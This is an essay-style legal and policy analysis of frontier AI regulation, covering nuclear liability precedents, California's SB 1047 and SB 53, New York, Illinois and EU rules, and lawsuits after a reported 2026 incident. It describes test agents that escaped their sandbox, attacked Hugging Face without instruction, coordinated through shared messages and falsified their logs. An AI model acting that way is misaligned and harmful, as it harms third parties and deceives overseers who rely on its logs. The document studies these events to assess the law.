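Seat belt regulation has been a success. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US required belts in new cars from 1968. Most Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws in 1984, yet belts have saved an estimated 8,900 lives a year. Requiring belts worked partly because they are simple and changed little, unlike AI models.

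Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies, unlike the tobacco industry, publish safety reports and invite outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they were not suggesting the two industries had the same motives. A more serious problem is that the warnings proved right in all three main cases. Including failed predictions, such as the weather control that lawyers prepared for in the 1960s, would make early action look less attractive.

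*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) objects more generally to an "analogy trap", in which policymakers treat AI as software, infrastructure or a platform and so overlook whatever does not fit the label. Hatz defends analogies on the narrower ground that it is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy could not work for AI. This justifies studying the older cases, but not copying their rules.

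### Nuclear liability

Nuclear power is a closer match than privacy for the possible size of the harm. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, because the industry would not build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the act pays for an accident:

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
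2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next $15 billion or so, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. A 5% surcharge on those shares can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide additional money.

After a severe release, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their position similar to strict liability.

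The scheme worked well in a moderate accident. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the litigation did not end until 2003.

No accident has drawn on the shared layer, and it might be too small. Public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be about $48 billion. Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so full payment would take almost seven years.

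Critics rightly call the cap a subsidy, and supporters rightly say it guarantees compensation that might otherwise come late or never. Because the cap weakens the financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents, prevention depends largely on federal licensing and inspection of reactors. Congress combined liability with regulation, as Shavell's model recommends when companies cannot pay for all the harm they might cause.

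Scholars have proposed similar schemes for AI. Kierans and colleagues think a liability cap could persuade developers to accept strict safety documentation. They also point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The White House has asked Congress for nearly the opposite rule for AI developers.

CSIS supports a federal backstop but doubts that the design used for nuclear power would work for AI. About a hundred reactors operate in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at one site, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. There are also few AI developers to share the losses. If five of them had to match the coverage that reactor owners jointly promise, each would have to promise about $3 billion, and the total would still cover less than 2% of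 a trillion-dollar disaster.

### What the precedents cannot show

Neural, genetic and biometric data are convenient precedents because legislatures passed statutes about them and lawyers disputed the results. There is less to study when older law handles a technology without attracting much attention, as when judges began to accept computer printouts as evidence. Choosing precedents because they are easy to study makes adapting existing law look worse than it is.

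Statutes may also look more effective than they are, because states that pass strict laws often already have worried voters and active lawyers. Miller and Tucker could partly adjust for this because states passed genetic laws at different times. The same adjustment is impossible for GINA, which applied to the whole country, and will be hard for frontier AI, because a few developers sell the same models almost everywhere. Hatz relays similar warnings about nuclear history, which happened only once and left a biased record.

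The three precedents also resemble one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. They are more useful for predicting how institutions will behave than for estimating how much a statute will improve safety. The table gives five predictions that events in 2026 could contradict. The first was made with some knowledge of the outcome, because Californian officials have already said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

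| Prediction | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the first serious incidents will fall outside the new statutes' definitions | Colorado's neural data law may not cover a headset's stress scores | Officials can apply the statutes to those incidents as written |
| Statutes that only officials can enforce will produce few early penalties | Texas waited almost 13 years to bring a biometric case | Several penalties or court orders in a statute's first year |
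| Developers will change their published policies before any official penalises them | Everalbum gave users in Texas and Washington a choice although neither state had enforced its law | Developers ignore the statutes until someone sues |
| People will sue under existing law quickly, but few courts will decide how careful a developer must be | The railway's genetic testing case and *Garcia* both settled | A final judgment that sets a standard of care |
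| Incidents will lead to many bills but little enacted law within the year | Congress took 13 years to pass GINA | Congress enacts a frontier AI statute in 2026 |

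## Frontier AI statutes and their first test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Six months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Legislators had wanted the state to be told about dangerous behaviour by frontier models, but officials concluded that, under the law's definitions, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. California had settled on those definitions after rejecting a stronger bill.

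### The bill that California vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the stronger bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the ability to shut the model down. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom about the bill and called the risks behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

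Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he also objected to strict standards that gave too little weight to whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection has some merit, but the law he signed a year later also depends on the size of the model and the company.

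After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group that wrote the 2025 California report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the group's advice. One draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, giving the small auditing industry time to grow, but the final text left them out. Wiener told a hearing that the attorney general would also lose the power to issue regulations (CalMatters transcript). Companies would send the state confidential assessments of the models they used internally, instead of publishing them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

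### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

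A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it handles a model that evades oversight while the company's own staff are using it. The company chooses its own approach to each topic, and it can loosen the framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

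This freedom matters because companies have used it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 makes such retreats visible but does not forbid them.

The law's other main duty, which applies to every frontier developer, is to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report is brief and covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised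 summary every year.

The definition of a critical safety incident depends partly on that of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

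Only the attorney general can enforce these duties in court, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they don't, because the penalty section applies only to large ones. Members of the public cannot sue under the act, though employees who work on safety can if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger.

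### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a broad definition of a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring the text close to California's. The signed law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which requires outside audits.

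Consistency between states makes compliance easier, but it can also mean that states copy each other's mistakes. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that the California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident identically. By moving towards California's text, New York gave up a definition that could have covered some incidents in which nobody was hurt.

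The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act requires developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, to document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

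The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed while Meta refused. Developers who sign agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether or not anyone was injured. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026.

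| Law | Incidents a developer must report | Outside audits | Other notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Loss of control, theft or failed safeguards that demonstrably raise the risk of catastrophe | Yearly | Developers must be able to shut a model down |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | None | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
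| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | None | 72-hour deadline |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same four kinds | Mandatory | Otherwise similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, which under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches | The code calls for outside evaluators in most cases | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

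A developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. The European duties already applied in July 2026, when the first serious incident occurred, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems, and had confined them to a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models got out anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

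The California Assembly's briefing paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. One was already on sale to the public and at least one was unreleased.

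Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published a report in late August. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a place where they could leave messages for one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

Other developers then checked their records. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. A test environment had been open to the internet by mistake, though the models had been told they had no internet access. Meta also disclosed an incident.

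### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, whether the office had received any reports under SB 53 (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Snow replied that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which part of the definition he meant.

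The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with what happened at Hugging Face.

| What the statute requires | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or copies them out, and this causes death or injury | Agents entered another company's systems, and nobody was hurt | No |
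| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Nobody was hurt, and no known loss came near $1 billion | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents escaped confinement during a hacking test, and some falsified their logs | Arguable |

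OpenAI's agents operated outside its control for days. The statute names this danger, but a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. The agents also carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was too small to meet that definition.

Only the deception rule can apply before anyone is hurt, and it has several conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified logs make deception much easier to argue, but that finding came out after Snow answered.

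The law excludes deception only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena agree that the exclusion arguably does not apply, though KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the sort of test OpenAI was running.

The hardest condition is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think a breach with limited losses and no injuries is too remote from mass death or a billion dollars of damage to meet it. The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a route to catastrophe, and a model that carries one out against a real company gives officials a reason to think a larger one is more likely. No court has decided between these readings, so Snow's answer is best understood as the office's interpretation.

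Officials may also have given the deception rule too little attention. The Assembly's briefing paper summarises the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and does not mention deception. Bauer-Kahan's summary at the hearing left it out too. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is true but does not explain why this incident fell outside the law.

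Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is that the duty to report depends on facts a company may learn only by investigating, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident pointed to a greater danger. Yet the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. For example, OpenAI's witness said at the August hearing that he could not classify the incident legally until the company had finished its investigation.

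Anthropic's cases exposed a different gap, since SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving less powerful models. Anthropic's witness said that a model below the frontier was involved in one of the cases, and asked whether the amount of training computation was still the right test.

SB 53 addressed a real danger, but its definition excluded one of the most likely forms of that danger. Similarly, Colorado's neural data law may not cover a headset's stress scores, and GINA does not cover life insurance.

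### Would the vetoed bill have helped?

"I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener told Mission Local, and the text of the vetoed bill gives him a good argument. Its definition of a reportable incident did not require injury. The definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Developers would have had 72 hours to report. But a reportable incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI could therefore have argued that this breach was too remote from a catastrophe, though that argument would have been harder to make.

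A report filed after the attack would have added little. Even if SB 53's 15-day deadline had run from the last day of the attack, a report would not have been due until 28 July, a week after OpenAI told the public. The earlier signs matter more. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Snow told the hearing that the company had seen similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. If that activity had been reportable within 15 days, the state would have heard about it by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to stop a test, but officials could at least have asked questions.

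The audits might have made more difference. SB 1047 would have made them compulsory from the start of 2026, so an outside firm might have examined OpenAI's testing arrangements before July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such losses of control. But an auditor checking whether a company followed its own safety plan might still have missed a weakness that the company's engineers had not noticed.

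Wiener was running for Congress when he made his claim, and in July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the vetoed bill, said they did not regret signing the letter to Newsom. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate the training method behind the incident, but Congress had passed no law doing so.

### OpenAI's request and California's response

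Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that 18 days later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

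OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's three cases. It would probably not include the case in which an Anthropic model filed real visa applications, since the model used a public form and did not need to break in.

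The request may also suit OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, cites an expert who thinks new rules could slow OpenAI's competitors, which may find the cost of extra security harder to absorb. *Law Proofing the Future* predicts this outcome from special legislation. But SB 53 applies only to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so it would not affect most start-ups. Smaller rivals trying to train models of the same size are the most likely to feel the cost.

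OpenAI asked in the last days of the 2026 session, which was too late. On 9 September, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua, one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still under development. As Xinhua describes them, the bills regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one.

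Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The results came out on 18 November. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the administration recommends that the state set minimum safety standards itself and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends wider incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

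Some of these proposals are stronger than SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, whereas the new proposals would let the state order a shutdown. They also address two of the main criticisms of SB 53, that companies choose their own standards and that nobody outside has to check them. But they are recommendations that the legislature would have to pass.

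By early December 2026, California had not changed the definition of a critical safety incident, and SB 53 does not require the state to revisit it. The Department of Technology must review parts of the law every year and send recommendations to the legislature, beginning by 1 January 2027. The review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who must comply, but not the definition of an incident. The attorney general also cannot lower the reporting threshold by regulation, because Wiener dropped that power from the bill in the final negotiations.

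### A law meant to produce evidence

The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators meant it as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. Under SB 53, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the 2025 report in which this approach first appeared, so the defence comes partly from people who designed the approach.

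It is also early to judge the law, which had been in force for only six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The emergency office's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step, and accept that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The Hugging Face case is a serious problem for this defence, because the law was supposed to provide information. Snow told the hearing that the state had learned of the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosures. Bauer-Kahan thought these disclosures would probably be more useful than anything the state received under SB 53, and said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

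Voluntary disclosure also has limits. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Arnold and Llerena point out that a voluntary system exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones, which gives every company a reason to disclose less.

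SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must address models that get around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI departed from its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the company had no duty to report the attack. The attorney general's office announced an investigation, and the state has since sued OpenAI over the incident under existing law.

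Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the emergency office, usually every three months. In principle, these could alert the state to problems before an attack. But the duty covers only the assessments a company chooses to make, and the law sets no minimum for how thorough they must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can reward a company for assessing its models less carefully, since it will then have less to report. They recommend setting minimum requirements for assessments and asking for short, confidential reports on a much wider range of incidents, with heavier demands only for the worst ones.

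## Existing law applied to frontier AI developers

On 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that long predate AI agents. One is the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following), California's general law against unfair business practices. The other is Civil Code section 3494, an 1872 provision that lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance.

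The state's claims are allegations. As of 17 November, the court had not ruled and OpenAI had not responded in court, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

### The unfair competition claim

The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state has to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and a state prosecutor does not have to show that anyone relied on the deception or lost money. Courts disagree about what counts as unfair. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy in an existing statute.

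The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which the state cites as evidence that its monitoring was weak.

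The unfairness allegations concern OpenAI's testing. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it sells but removes them for experiments, and the state alleges that it ran models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of. Bonta also alleges that the July attack was one of many. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) lists some others, including thousands of packages that agents uploaded to RubyGems, a public software library, and about 17,000 edits they made to the site DseWiki. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

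Deception is probably the easier of the two to prove. A judge would only have to decide whether OpenAI did what it said it was doing, not how securely a developer must confine an AI agent. In its case against the photo app Everalbum, the Federal Trade Commission also compared a company's statements with its conduct. OpenAI could reply that its statements described aims or were too general to mislead anyone, and much of what AI companies publish about safety is general.

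### How much OpenAI could owe

The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the unlawful ones. It is also seeking up to $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on how a court counts violations, as with fingerprint scans in Illinois.

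| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for each defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each hacking action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

Penalties could be larger if a court counted each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual brochures and other communications as separate violations, at $1,250 each.

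### The nuisance claim

In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

Bonta argues that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing practice of testing powerful models without adequate security, which endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the July attack is evidence of the danger. The state also notes that RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May and removed more than 500 packages. It argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

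American courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. Several Californian cities and counties sued lead paint manufacturers, and an appeals court ruled largely in their favour in 2017 because the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But the case, which began in 2000, did not end until a $305 million settlement in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a legal product.

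OpenAI's position is closer to that of the paint companies, because the state alleges that OpenAI knew of the hazard and had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade. A court order could also work better here than it did for paint, because the paint was already on people's walls, while OpenAI still controls its tests and could change them the next day. The state will find it harder to show that a risk of future attacks on unidentified computers already interferes with the public's rights. Bonta told reporters that "these risks are no longer hypothetical", which is true of break-ins at software companies, but the attacks on power grids and hospitals he gave as examples are still predictions.

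OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said most of the cases it had found were of low severity (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

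Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. This is a weak defence for OpenAI, since the 1932 tugboat ruling established that an industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care. It is a better argument about the remedy, because if Bonta wins, the judge's order will bind only OpenAI, leaving its competitors free to test as before.

### Why SB 53 is missing

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision but not SB 53. In principle, a breach of SB 53 could make a practice unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law, but news accounts of the suit mention no such claim.

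Some of the facts would fall under SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework, or its ban on materially false statements about doing so. If the Preparedness Framework counts as such a framework, the missing monitoring could be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, the same as the maximum for 400 violations of the older law.

The older laws may have been more attractive because of their remedies. SB 53 provides only for a money penalty, which OpenAI could easily afford, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law a judge can order the company to change how it tests. General law also gave the state the power to investigate by subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for documents at the end of September, in a formal inquiry into the attack. The state alleges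 that OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The subpoena has not yet produced a full list of incidents.

### A hacking claim without the hacked company

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small nonprofit, sued OpenAI seven weeks before the state did. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer knowingly and without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's main argument: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

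The computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST is not the owner. It therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, treating the hacking as an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs can do this only if they have lost money or property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the attack that they could have spent on other work. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but briefing people about AI incidents is close to what LASST exists to do.

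The word "knowingly" is another obstacle, because OpenAI did not intend the attack. LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group cites the METR report's finding that some agents described their own conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees know, but whether that extends to its software is a new question, and a judge could easily decide that it does not.

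LASST is seeking a court order barring OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not done so.

### A suit to stop frontier development

Whitmer is also a lawyer in a much larger case. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own statements. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors about losses that insurers might be unable to cover.

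Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
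- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Only the hacking plainly breaks an existing law. No statute forbids a company to build a superintelligent system, so the plaintiffs' other claims depend on the vaguer idea of unfairness or on the argument that the conduct is a public nuisance. California courts can also decline an unfair competition case if deciding it would mean setting complex economic policy or doing a regulator's job, and a request to halt an industry gives them reason to do so. The state's supreme court took a similar view in John Moore's case, when it left the legislature to decide whether scientists must check the origin of the cells they use.

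As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded in court. CBS News has reported a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If a company coordinated with its rivals to satisfy the first group of plaintiffs, it could strengthen this second case.

### Federal demands and Florida's suit

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating under general consumer protection law. In mid-October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry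 could lead it to change how it designs its models.

These demands are not accusations of lawbreaking. If the commission brings a case, misleading safety claims would again be the simplest basis. An unfairness case would require substantial injury to consumers, and the agents' known targets were mostly organisations. The commission generally cannot fine a first offender, but it could obtain a settlement order, in effect a set of rules for one developer. Such orders usually last twenty years, and a company that breaks one faces penalties.

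Florida had sued first, on 1 June. Its case is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and violations of the state's deceptive practices act. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times California's. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

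On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing, but the motion does not appear to have prompted the pause. According to California's complaint, OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, three days before the motion, and ended it on 1 October. Florida's June lawsuit may have contributed, as may the attack and the publicity that followed.

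### Garcia and the chatbot cases

The older and more numerous cases concern people who say a chatbot harmed them. The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability law doesn't cover the app because it is a service.

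In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed the product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not those about the ideas the chatbot expressed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cites a journalist who called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco" moment, and notes that the judge later refused to let the defendants appeal immediately.

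The comparison is premature because the parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeals court could review the judge's reasoning. Other plaintiffs can cite the ruling, but it doesn't bind other judges.

Similar claims against OpenAI followed. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused ChatGPT in ways its terms prohibited, so a court may have to decide whether that misuse was foreseeable. Cedric Lacey sued in November 2025 over the death of his 17-year-old son, Amaurie, which he blames on ChatGPT's design, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. The eight state lawsuits that Boone describes make related accusations about children and about dangerous medical advice.

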